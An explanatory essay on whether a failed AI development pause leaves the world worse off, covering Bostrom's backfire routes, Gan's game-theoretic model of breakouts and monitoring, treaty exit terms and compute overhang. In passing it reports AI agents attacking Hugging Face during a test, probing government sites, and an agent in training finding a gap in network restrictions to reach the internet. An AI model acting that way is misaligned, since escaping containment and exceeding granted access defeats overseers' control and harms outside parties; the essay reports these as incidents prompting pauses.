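# Whether an AI pause that later collapses leaves the world worse off than no pause

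## What counts as a failed pause

An AI pause is a deliberate halt, or near halt, to making frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) more capable. A single developer can pause, a government can order its companies to pause, or several states can agree to. People who favour a pause want time for safety research, and for law and institutions to catch up. Some critics grant that the time would be useful but worry that a pause that breaks down early could leave the world in more danger than if nobody had tried.

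Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training models beyond the current frontier for three years, and let inspectors check that their largest data centres are idle. Fourteen months later, American intelligence finds what looks like a hidden training site in China. China denies it, the United States withdraws, and within weeks companies in both countries are training again. The two countries now have more chips and less trust than when they stopped, but they also have fourteen months of safety research that they might otherwise have rushed or skipped. Whether this leaves the world worse off than if they had never negotiated depends a good deal on which scenarios are compared. There is no precedent to consult, because no two states have ever signed such an agreement.

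### Four outcomes and one comparison

A pause collapses when it ends before meeting its purpose. This can happen through defection, when a party breaks the terms, through political reversal, when a government or company drops the policy, or through secret development. The American withdrawal is a political reversal. Secret development caused it if the intelligence was right; otherwise, the pause collapsed even though both sides had complied.

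An attempt is the decision to push for a pause, and it can end in four ways. The pause may hold until it has served its purpose. It may expire as planned, with both countries resuming after three years whether or not the researchers have finished. It may collapse, as it does here in month fourteen. Or no government may adopt it, leaving only the campaign. A planned expiry is not a collapse, because both sides know the date and can prepare for it, and neither has accused the other of cheating. It can still do some of the same damage, since chips accumulate either way.

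Whether a collapsed pause left the world worse off depends on how everything that happened from the start of the pause, including after its collapse, compares with what would have happened without the attempt. If a pause lasted fourteen months, for example, American and Chinese companies would otherwise have spent those months improving their models. A collapsed pause will usually turn out worse than one that held, but that doesn't show whether the attempt was worth making. Two states that cannot keep an agreement for two years probably distrusted each other at the start and would have raced without one. A bitter race after the collapse therefore counts against the attempt only to the extent that it is more bitter than the race that would have happened anyway.

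A collapsed pause and no pause can differ in the probability of catastrophe, meaning a disaster from which humanity could not recover, such as AI systems permanently taking power from people. They can also differ in who ends up controlling AI. For example, a collapse might leave the risk of an AI takeover unchanged but give the most capable systems to whichever party cheated.

Even if a pause collapses and clearly leaves the world worse off than no attempt, that does not make the attempt a mistake, because the people who decided on it could not know which of the four outcomes they would get. Judging their decision requires probabilities for all four.

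### Three kinds of pause

How a pause can end depends on who is pausing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes three cases.

In the first kind of pause, a frontrunner stops and uses up its lead. A lead is the number of months by which a developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival, so a company with a six-month lead can stop for up to six months without falling behind. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive. It needs no regulator or enforcement, and it is unlikely to become permanent because it lapses once a competitor catches up. But it can last only as long as the lead, which Bostrom currently puts at a small number of months, and he says it is unclear who is ahead. This kind of pause also makes expiry harder to distinguish from collapse. When a rival draws level and the company resumes, the pause has expired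 if the company meant only to use up its lead, but it has collapsed if the company had promised to wait until it had solved some safety problem.

A government moratorium can last longer but carries more risks. Bostrom lists bureaucracy, a shift of AI work into the military, and coups by leaders who already hold office. Officials who impose a moratorium on technical grounds are more likely to lift it in time than a government that came to power by opposing AI.

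The third kind is an international prohibition, as in the case of the United States and China. According to Bostrom, tight enforcement everywhere would leave nowhere for development to continue, so the ban may become permanent, and the enforcement system may itself become oppressive. If enforcement is loose, development continues in the least cooperative states and in signatories' covert programmes. The measures that make a collapse less likely therefore make it harder to end the pause when it should end. Bostrom sees some room for a smaller agreement, in which two closely matched states suspend large training runs for a fixed period and admit inspectors.

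### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits. Ten of them lead to one or more of four kinds of damage.

| Kind of damage | Routes on Bostrom's list |
|---|---|
| A sudden jump in AI progress | Hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so AI leaps ahead when it lifts, in a world with no practice at living with the models in between |
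| A harder race | The push for a pause advertises how much AI matters strategically; signatories accuse each other of cheating; a recession makes people see the world as a fight over fixed resources |
| Secret projects | Work goes underground or moves to less scrupulous actors; an exemption for national security shifts it to the military; signatories run covert programmes |
| A discredited safety movement | The pause comes too early and looks pointless; nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows; agitation turns extreme and polarises opinion; AI firms close ranks and sideline safety researchers |

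The jump in the first row depends largely on compute, which is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Companies can keep accumulating compute while training is paused, then use all of it for development on the day the pause ends.

The other four routes don't fit the table well. Two of them, a permanent ban and a slide towards totalitarian control, are dangers of a pause that holds too well. The third is regulation that adds paperwork without improving safety. The fourth is that a pause prolongs the world's exposure to the dangers of existing AI and to other dangers that better AI might have reduced.

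Five of the fourteen outcomes can occur without a pause. A call for a pause can produce bad regulation, go unheeded and discredit the people who made it, intensify geopolitical competition, radicalise some of its supporters, or provoke the industry into pushing back. An attempt that never leads to a pause can therefore still leave the world worse off, and any assessment of whether to try should count that possibility as well as the possibility of collapse.

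Bostrom calls these possibilities "many and quite plausible" but attaches no probabilities to them, so listing them doesn't show that the expected effect is bad. He also mentions benefits that a failed campaign could leave behind, such as more money for safety work as an easier alternative to pausing, or more serious preparation for advanced AI in general. His larger argument concerns the harm of delay to people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day of causes that advanced AI might one day prevent. That harm grows with the length of the pause, so it counts more against a pause that holds than against one that collapses after fourteen months. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt pauses in general and has little to do with the fear of a failed one.

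### Adding up the danger

Longer exposure to existing AI means more time under state hazard, which is the risk of catastrophe per month from having AI of a given capability in existence, even if nobody improves it. Criminals can misuse such a model, and agents built on it can misbehave. Step hazard is the risk that comes with each further gain in capability, when developers train a system whose behaviour nobody has yet seen. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to surgery for heart disease, where the patient runs a small risk on each day of waiting and a large one on the operating table. The waiting corresponds to state hazard and the operation to step hazard, except that step hazard is spread over many smaller operations, assuming capability rises model by model.

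A pause stops the steps, but the state hazard continues. It also gives researchers time to build safety knowledge, meaning methods for understanding and testing AI and for making it do what its developers intend. That should make the later steps less dangerous.

To turn hazards into a probability, add up all the hazards along a course of events, month by month and step by step, and write H for the total. The probability of a catastrophe somewhere along the way is then

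1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. The exponential is there because probabilities of this kind do not simply add. Take two periods, each with a 50 percent risk. The world survives the first half of the time, and the second in half of those cases, so it comes through both with a probability of 25 percent. The total risk is 75 percent, where plain addition would have given 100. Each period contributes a hazard of 0.693. These do add, to H = 1.386, and 1 − e^(−1.386) is 0.75.

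*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, also uses 75 percent as an example figure. There it is the chance of an irreversible AI takeover if companies go at full speed from AI that automates coding to AI that outdoes top experts at nearly everything. The example figure falls to about 40 percent, or an H of 0.51, with regulation that still keeps the United States ahead of China. The group offers these numbers only to make its proposal concrete.

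The formula, with invented inputs, also shows how a collapsed pause could leave the world better or worse off than no pause. Let H be 1.386 with no attempt, all of it step hazard. A fourteen-month pause adds a state hazard of 0.005 a month, for a total of 0.07. Safety research in that time cuts the step hazard by a fifth, to 1.109. H is now 1.179 and the risk is 69 percent, so the world has gained from the pause even though it collapsed. But the collapse may itself make the remaining steps more dangerous, because companies rush or hide what they are doing. If it raises the hazard of those steps by more than about 19 percent, the attempt has done harm overall. Nobody knows the true inputs, and small changes in them are enough to reverse the result.

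### Where matters stand in late 2026

Most prominent proposals of 2026 are for "pacing", which is weaker than a pause. In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. The AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean moderating when AI above a given level of capability arrives. Its first option, however, is a true but temporary pause, in which the government would forbid companies to improve their frontier models, for instance by making them use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group regards this as a stopgap until better rules are ready. It says some progress could continue during the pause, because companies might prepare training data in advance and their engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models.

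In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, called for slower progress but wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He dismisses the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, arguing that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He thinks an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. This fits Bostrom's view that a pause adds the most safety late in development, and that pausing too early can spoil the chance of another pause.

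Amodei still opposes a general pause. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. This concern is as much about who controls AI as about catastrophe. The essay instead proposes legislation, including a speed limit on AI that builds the next AI. Anthropic already uses a 14-day version of this limit internally, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

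The politics are unsettled. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, but objects that the industry should not police itself, least of all under the company that is winning. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

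The only real pauses so far have been OpenAI's. It first halted development in the summer, after its agents attacked the AI startup Hugging Face during a test. In August OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that attack, along with early signs that a coming model might cross the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. The second pause came after an agent in training found a gap in the network restrictions on 20 September and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that training run and then all training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further.

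Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 23 October the company said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access. This pause ended as intended, since OpenAI had stated a condition for resuming and resumed once it judged that it had met it. But the pause is weak evidence about harder cases because it lasted a few weeks at most, had a narrow purpose, and involved no other party who could defect. OpenAI says that even this pause hurt its competitive position. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company now wants rival labs to adopt shared thresholds at which each must show that its safeguards work before going further, because a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to the others.

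## How a pause breaks down

When OpenAI paused in 2026, no other party could cheat, and the pause depended only on OpenAI's continued support. A joint pause by two rival states can break down if either state secretly continues development while the other complies, or if either openly abandons the pause after its government changes or its economy weakens.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), examines the problem of cheating. In Gan's example, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving frontier AI for three years while they continue safety research. Gan asks how long each can count on detecting a breakout, meaning a secret advance by one party while the other complies, early enough to respond. The numbers describe a scenario, partly borrowed from the AI Futures Project, and are not meant as estimates for any real country.

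### How fast a follower catches up

A trailing country progresses by doing its own research and by picking up methods the leader has already worked out, which Gan calls diffusion. Its own research adds a fixed amount *a* to its capability each month. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G, so it is fast when the follower is far behind and slows as the follower has less left to copy.

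Suppose the leader halts and the follower does not. The gap then shrinks by *a* + δG a month, and it reaches zero after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where u = δG₀/*a* and G₀ is the gap on the day the leader halts. In words, u is the ratio of diffusion to own research on that day.

If u = 3.9 and δ = 0.132, diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's speed at the start, and the follower catches up with a halted leader in ln(4.9)/0.132 ≈ 12 months. This follower was only six months behind, meaning that the leader had been at its level six months earlier. The leader therefore stays ahead for twice as long as its lead would suggest. A follower that kept up the same starting pace entirely through its own research would draw level in six months.

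In Gan's full model, research speeds up as AI and compute improve, and diffusion initially accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured that share. Gan derived it from the AI Futures Project's guess that a follower would need about a year to catch up with a halted leader, so the model is not evidence for that guess.

In a mutual pause, this catch-up time sets the response window, the time in which a compliant party can still detect and answer a breakout. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader finds out and restarts within 12 months, the leader is still ahead when it restarts.

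### When cheating pays

Gan then asks whether either country would want to break out. Surviving is worth 1 to each country, and controlling the most advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two split evenly if they race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country then faces four possible payoffs:

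| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival never responds | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It goes on pausing while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does. Both therefore advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

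Monitoring makes a breakout risky. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and the cheating country ends up in a race worth 1.0. If they miss it, the cheating country gets 3.2. If q is the chance of getting caught in time, the expected value of cheating is 3.2 − 2.2q, which drops below 2.5, the value of complying, once q exceeds 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. The threat to restart is believable because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by restarting but only 0.6 by waiting.

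How much monitoring this takes depends on the response window. If inspectors produce m findings a month on average, their chance of missing a breakout for w months is e^(−mw). That chance has to be no more than 68 percent, which means that mw must be at least 0.383. The monitoring needed for deterrence is therefore

m ≥ 0.383 / w

and with a 12-month window it is 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months.

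Both countries must also be willing to accept the monitoring. In Gan's model, monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Before subtracting this, pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Deterring a breakout requires m to be at least 0.383/w, so both conditions can hold only if the window w is at least 6.89 months. With a shorter window, monitoring strong enough to deter a breakout would lower each country's payoff by more than it gains from pausing, and the countries would rather race.

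This deterrence is weak. At the threshold, a country that broke out would still succeed about 68 percent of the time. Even with the most monitoring the two countries would pay for at the start, a breakout would have a 51 percent chance of success. Lowering that chance to 10 percent would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. The arrangement works only if a rival government's calculation roughly matches Gan's. A government that cares more about controlling AI, or underestimates the inspectors, may break out anyway and will probably succeed.

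### Why the agreement weakens with time

Countries can keep buying chips during a pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. Neither country's best AI improves during the pause, so the gap between them stays the same. But a follower that breaks out of the pause in month 12 has twice the research capacity it had on the first day, so it closes that gap sooner.

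| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, and the agreement becomes worth less than that at month 18.9, when catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. This can happen even if neither country has cheated. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout has become too burdensome to be worthwhile, and less monitoring would no longer deter one. Comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal the change.

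A fixed standard for inspections goes out of date in the same way. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret programme are fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow in month 12, when the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up.

Month 18.9 depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
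| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has the leader's compute but is still six months behind | never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
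| Both do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |

Each month the leader takes to restart its programme shortens the life of the agreement by about four months. With cheap monitoring, the limit of 31.8 months is set by the pause's scheduled end, because so little of the three years then remains that the leader will restart on schedule before a breakout can succeed. A planned end date can therefore protect a pause in its last months, and Gan suggests scheduling an earlier restart as one way to keep an agreement within its limits.

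A pause is hardest for closely matched rivals. A follower with as much compute as the leader relies on its own research, which does not slow down as the gap closes, and it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country in the example would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the two could at least start a pause. This matters for the United States and China if China's compute grows towards America's, even if America's lead in AI stays the same.

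The most useful term negotiators could add is matched safety research, in which both countries commit to the same safety programme and let each other check it. Gan assumes that the follower would otherwise learn about AI safety half as fast as the leader. In the simulation, matching the two lowers the chance of catastrophe after a completed three-year pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about a third. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent chance of catastrophe in the game, lowering it to 6.8 percent. Pausing together is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so each country has less reason to break out and will pay more for monitoring. The shortest workable window falls from 6.89 months to 5.44, and the agreement holds until month 25.5. The gain disappears only if checking the safety research adds more than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

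### What the dates depend on

Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and that different values produce very different agreements. The game's 40 percent risk is low compared with the AI Futures Project's example figure of 75 percent for a full-speed rush. On the simulation's own numbers, a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A leader that believed this would rather let a cheating rival win than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the threat is credible from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

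Gan also counts the leader as beaten once the follower passes its frozen frontier, which may be too pessimistic. In the same simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full three years. But the leader is still the first to reach AI that outperforms top experts, in month 39.6, because its own research is so much faster once it restarts. In that case, a follower's breakout is dangerous only if even a temporary lead matters, for instance because the follower can use it militarily before the leader recovers.

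Two other simplifications may make the agreement look sturdier than it is. Gan fixes the window for catching a breakout by the leader at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the agreement can fail as early as month 12.4. Gan also assumes that every finding is true, which rules out the American withdrawal imagined earlier, over a suspected training site that may not have existed. False alarms like that could easily end a real pause before month 18.9. However, Gan also leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier.

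The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates. It follows from the growth of compute, and it holds in every variant Gan tries that has a window at all. The window would stop shrinking if the follower's research capacity stopped growing, so an agreement that also limited new chips would last longer.

### Whether self-interest is enough

In Gan's game, both countries racing remains a stable outcome even when monitoring is affordable, because each will cheat if it expects the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how frightened two states must be before a moratorium on superintelligence is in each one's interest, even without inspectors.

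Their states choose once, between racing and pausing. A state that pauses accepts a lower chance of winning but adds no risk of its own, while a win by a state that raced carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They measure the cost of catastrophe, C, against the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. P is the chance that the rival would win if both paused. A state prefers to pause, given that its rival pauses, when

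C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

For two evenly matched states, P is one half. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), each state will match the other's pause if it thinks catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A companion formula puts the threshold for pausing even while the rival races at about 8.9. Both states race below 1.6 and pause above 8.9. Between the two thresholds, both pausing and both racing are stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. A less lopsided prize makes states much more willing to match a pause. With W at 0.7, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8.

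A big lead makes a moratorium harder to reach and keep. The leader is willing to pause because it expects to win anyway, but a state far behind will pause only if it puts C at about 4.2 or higher. Gan similarly finds that a follower is more tempted to break out if it expects less than half of the control in a race. Evenly matched rivals need the least fear to want a moratorium, but they also have the least time to catch each other breaking one.

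The states in the model choose only once, so it cannot be used to predict whether a moratorium that suits both of them today will still suit them in two years. The cost that matters is the one governments perceive, and Roussel and colleagues think it has been rising. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to share safety test results with the US government. But President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

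### Governments that change their minds

The order required much less of companies than a pause would, but it still lasted less than 15 months, because a president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature. A pause imposed by executive order would be as easy to end. Roussel and colleagues admit that their model treats a country as one rational actor, when an American administration is also trying to win the next election and may choose what helps it in the short term.

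By Gan's formulas, a small change in one government's estimate of risk could undo a pause, even if China has done nothing and inspections work perfectly. Suppose a new government estimates the risk of catastrophe in a race at 25 percent, down from its predecessor's 40 percent. Its gain from pausing together falls from 1.5 to 1.05, and the response window the agreement needs rises from 6.89 months to about 13, which is longer than the 12 months available even on the first day.

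A government can also reverse itself without an election. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on 1 July. The same administration had earlier scrapped its predecessor's reporting rules, which were much less strict. The restriction covered the release of models, not their training, and its short duration does not necessarily mean it failed. But the episode shows how fast American policy can move in either direction when the executive acts alone.

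Financial interests favour resuming AI development after a pause. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superintelligence, describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The more the economy, the armed forces and ordinary people depend on AI, the more visible the losses from restraining it. Investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that progress will continue. AI companies already lobby against regulation, will probably lobby against restraint too, and may use their own systems to sway the public. Barnett is writing about whether governments could begin a pause, but the same pressures would bear on a government that had already begun one, and they would grow as the losses mounted. Barnett thinks governments could reverse the companies' influence but would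 struggle to reverse society's dependence on AI.

Gan's baseline assumes this problem is small. It sets the cost of pausing at 0.2 and the cost of development at 0.8, and that saving supplies 0.6 of the 1.5 that each country gains. If pausing cost 0.45 instead, still well below the cost of development, the formulas would rule out the agreement from the first day. Much therefore depends on what a pause forbids. Barnett's version would let companies keep running and selling the AI they already have, which would preserve a good part of their revenue and avoid disrupting their customers.

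Governments can also let a pause lapse by doing nothing. Many proposals cap the compute that a developer may use to train a model. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute, and Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. A cap that stops frontier training in its first year may therefore stop very little by its third. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research into better methods, which Barnett expects to be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months. Opponents can block each tightening, so the agreement may remain in force long after it has stopped limiting developers.

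A change in world politics could also end a pause. A war between the United States and China would cut off the diplomacy that an agreement needs and give both sides a military reason to build stronger AI. Less dramatically, more countries could become capable of frontier development or stop following either power's lead, and the two governments could then no longer get everyone else to take part.

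### How states may leave

International agreements usually let countries withdraw. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a single country may leave early. Several arms treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and the state itself decides whether they have. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under such a clause in 2002. It has also left the Paris climate agreement, rejoined it and given notice again, each time after a change of president.

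Finke proposes a five-year agreement, assuming that its members are China and the NATO countries and that its main rule is a cap on training compute. During the five years, a new organisation would work out how to tell when it is safe to loosen the limits. If the members could not agree on the organisation's proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. With a fixed term, developers who expect no renewal will spend the last months preparing to speed up development as soon as the agreement ends.

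Members could also withdraw on four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of this kind so far took about four months, so members should be able to leave in that time. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

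The draft treaty from MIRI would make leaving much harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, potentially decades. The treaty has no end date. A state may withdraw over extraordinary events, but it must give 12 months' notice and spend that year helping the others make sure that it cannot build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or permanently disable them.

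Even then, it could face "Protective Actions" if it is developing superintelligence or about to begin. The draft provides for these against any such state, inside or outside the treaty, and they range from cyber sabotage to air strikes on data centres. Members should try sanctions and other pressure first, except in emergencies. They also promise not to retaliate when another member takes a measured action of this kind.

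The two notice periods differ because the proposals guard against different dangers. Finke wants members to be able to leave before an outsider overtakes them, while Scher and colleagues want to keep a departing member from overtaking everyone else. After the first day, the response window in Gan's example is always shorter than a year, so an open departure with a year's notice would give the others more time to respond than a secret breakout.

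But none of this works unless a state gives notice that it is leaving. A state that cheats secretly keeps the chips it would certainly lose by announcing its departure, and it may never get caught. Strict exit terms therefore make cheating more attractive relative to leaving, and Finke warns that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make effective. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

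The draft treaty sets short deadlines for investigating suspected cheating. A state under suspicion has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the treaty's executive council calls for an inspection, the state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. A delay of days hardly matters compared with Gan's response window. But the council can order an inspection only by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own site. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and choose whether to live with the doubt, withdraw from the treaty or attack.

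### A reason to keep complying

Monitoring and exit terms both assume that the states still want the agreement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that such plans fail because of this assumption. Inspectors can detect whether a state has broken an observable rule, but they cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule while its technology, leaders and relative power are all changing.

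Friedman criticises Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two countries would move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that both can audit, and would raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would pause for some years, with AI at about the level of the most gifted humans. The plan should work even if each side expects the other to cheat whenever it can.

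Friedman argues that the US-China deal proposed in Plan A fails as a bargain, however well the inspections work. It attracts China by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, concessions the United States is unlikely to make. But China would see a deal that preserved America's lead as an attempt to hold it down. The deal also requires each government to do what it is worst at. The United States would have to take command of private companies within a few years, despite Congress and the courts, and China would have to open its military-linked research to inspection. Friedman reports that Plan A itself puts the risk of the deal breaking down or suffering serious damage within ten years at about 48 percent.

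The best reply is that the motive comes from the benefits of the agreement rather than from monitoring. In Gan's game, each country gains 1.5 by avoiding a race. Monitoring lets them collect that gain without fear of being cheated, and the terms of the agreement can increase it. Matched safety research increases it by making the pause safer, and Plan A's rising ceiling does so by giving both countries better AI while they comply, so that neither has to choose between the agreement and progress. Terms can also make leaving less rewarding. Under Plan A, if the deal broke down, the parties would destroy the computing power added since it began, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

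The motive does not have to last forever either. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says it expects a complete and permanent pause to fall apart within years or decades. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two countries should get what they want from a deal within a decade or two, before it breaks down.

This answers Friedman only for states that continue to fear a race more than they hope to win it. Gan assumes each country's values stay fixed from one review to the next, but Friedman's main point is that they will change. Better terms can help an agreement survive a moderately more sceptical government or moderately higher costs, but not a government that has stopped believing in the danger.

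Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that each side can take back, backed by domestic laws that could survive a change of leadership. The parties would then have less to lose from a breakdown, though the agreement would also stop much less AI development. The objection has less force against a short pause, because compute, leaders and the balance of power have less time to change. An eighteen-month pause that starts early in a president's term can end before the next American presidential election, whereas a ten-year agreement has to last through at least two.

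## Whether AI advances dangerously fast after a pause ends

In Gan's example, compute grows throughout the pause and shortens the response window. This growth, known as a compute overhang, could also cause harm after the pause if AI then improves faster than anyone can test it. Governments can arrange a slow restart when a pause expires as planned, but when it collapses they have just stopped cooperating, and nobody is likely to hold back.

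### What keeps growing during a pause

Chips are the main concern. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) reports that the compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If a pause forbids training but lets companies keep serving customers, they still have a reason to buy chips and the revenue to pay for them, and they can use many of those chips for training later. A pause that everyone expected to last would probably weaken demand for chips, since companies also buy them for training.

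Algorithms would improve too, though more slowly, because researchers would have fewer large models to test their ideas on. Data could also accumulate if companies used their existing models to generate it. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy data generated by outside AI and not to train on anything their customers do with their models. Investors who expect the pause to end would also set aside money for the restart.

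Holding back only some of the inputs to AI progress can make the others more dangerous. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a contribution to a 2023 debate, adds up investment, chip efficiency and software efficiency, and assumes that runaway progress starts once the total reaches a fixed level. If a pause slows software while investment and chip efficiency keep growing, the world reaches that level with more chips and cruder software. Many easy software improvements then remain to be found, and there are more chips to run the AI researchers that will find them. In the model, tripling the pace of early investment, which has a similar effect to a software pause, roughly doubles the top speed of progress. Its author chose several inputs arbitrarily, so only the direction of the effect is informative.

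### The debate of 2023

That debate followed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which asked AI companies to pause for six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* sets out the overhang argument against such a pause. According to this argument, chips would keep improving in the meantime, so AI would catch up in one jump when the pause ended. Developers can find and fix faults more easily when each system is only a little stronger than the last, so the jump would leave everyone less safe than gradual progress would.

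Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* makes the fullest case that AI would advance dangerously fast after a pause ends. Astral Codex Ten quotes her as arguing that political pressure to lift the pause would mount as countries outside it caught up, and that governments would find it hard to lift it gradually. The size of the resulting jump in AI capabilities would depend on chip prices. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause.

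Those figures now look modest. Compute grows mainly because companies buy many more chips, and if it doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold in two years. A pause that would have seemed short enough to be harmless in 2023 could leave a large overhang today.

The history of other technologies shows little sign of overhangs, however. The closest match among several hundred graphs of technological progress is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when World War II diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers could get these engines, they broke the record repeatedly for two years, though it never quite returned to its pre-war trend.

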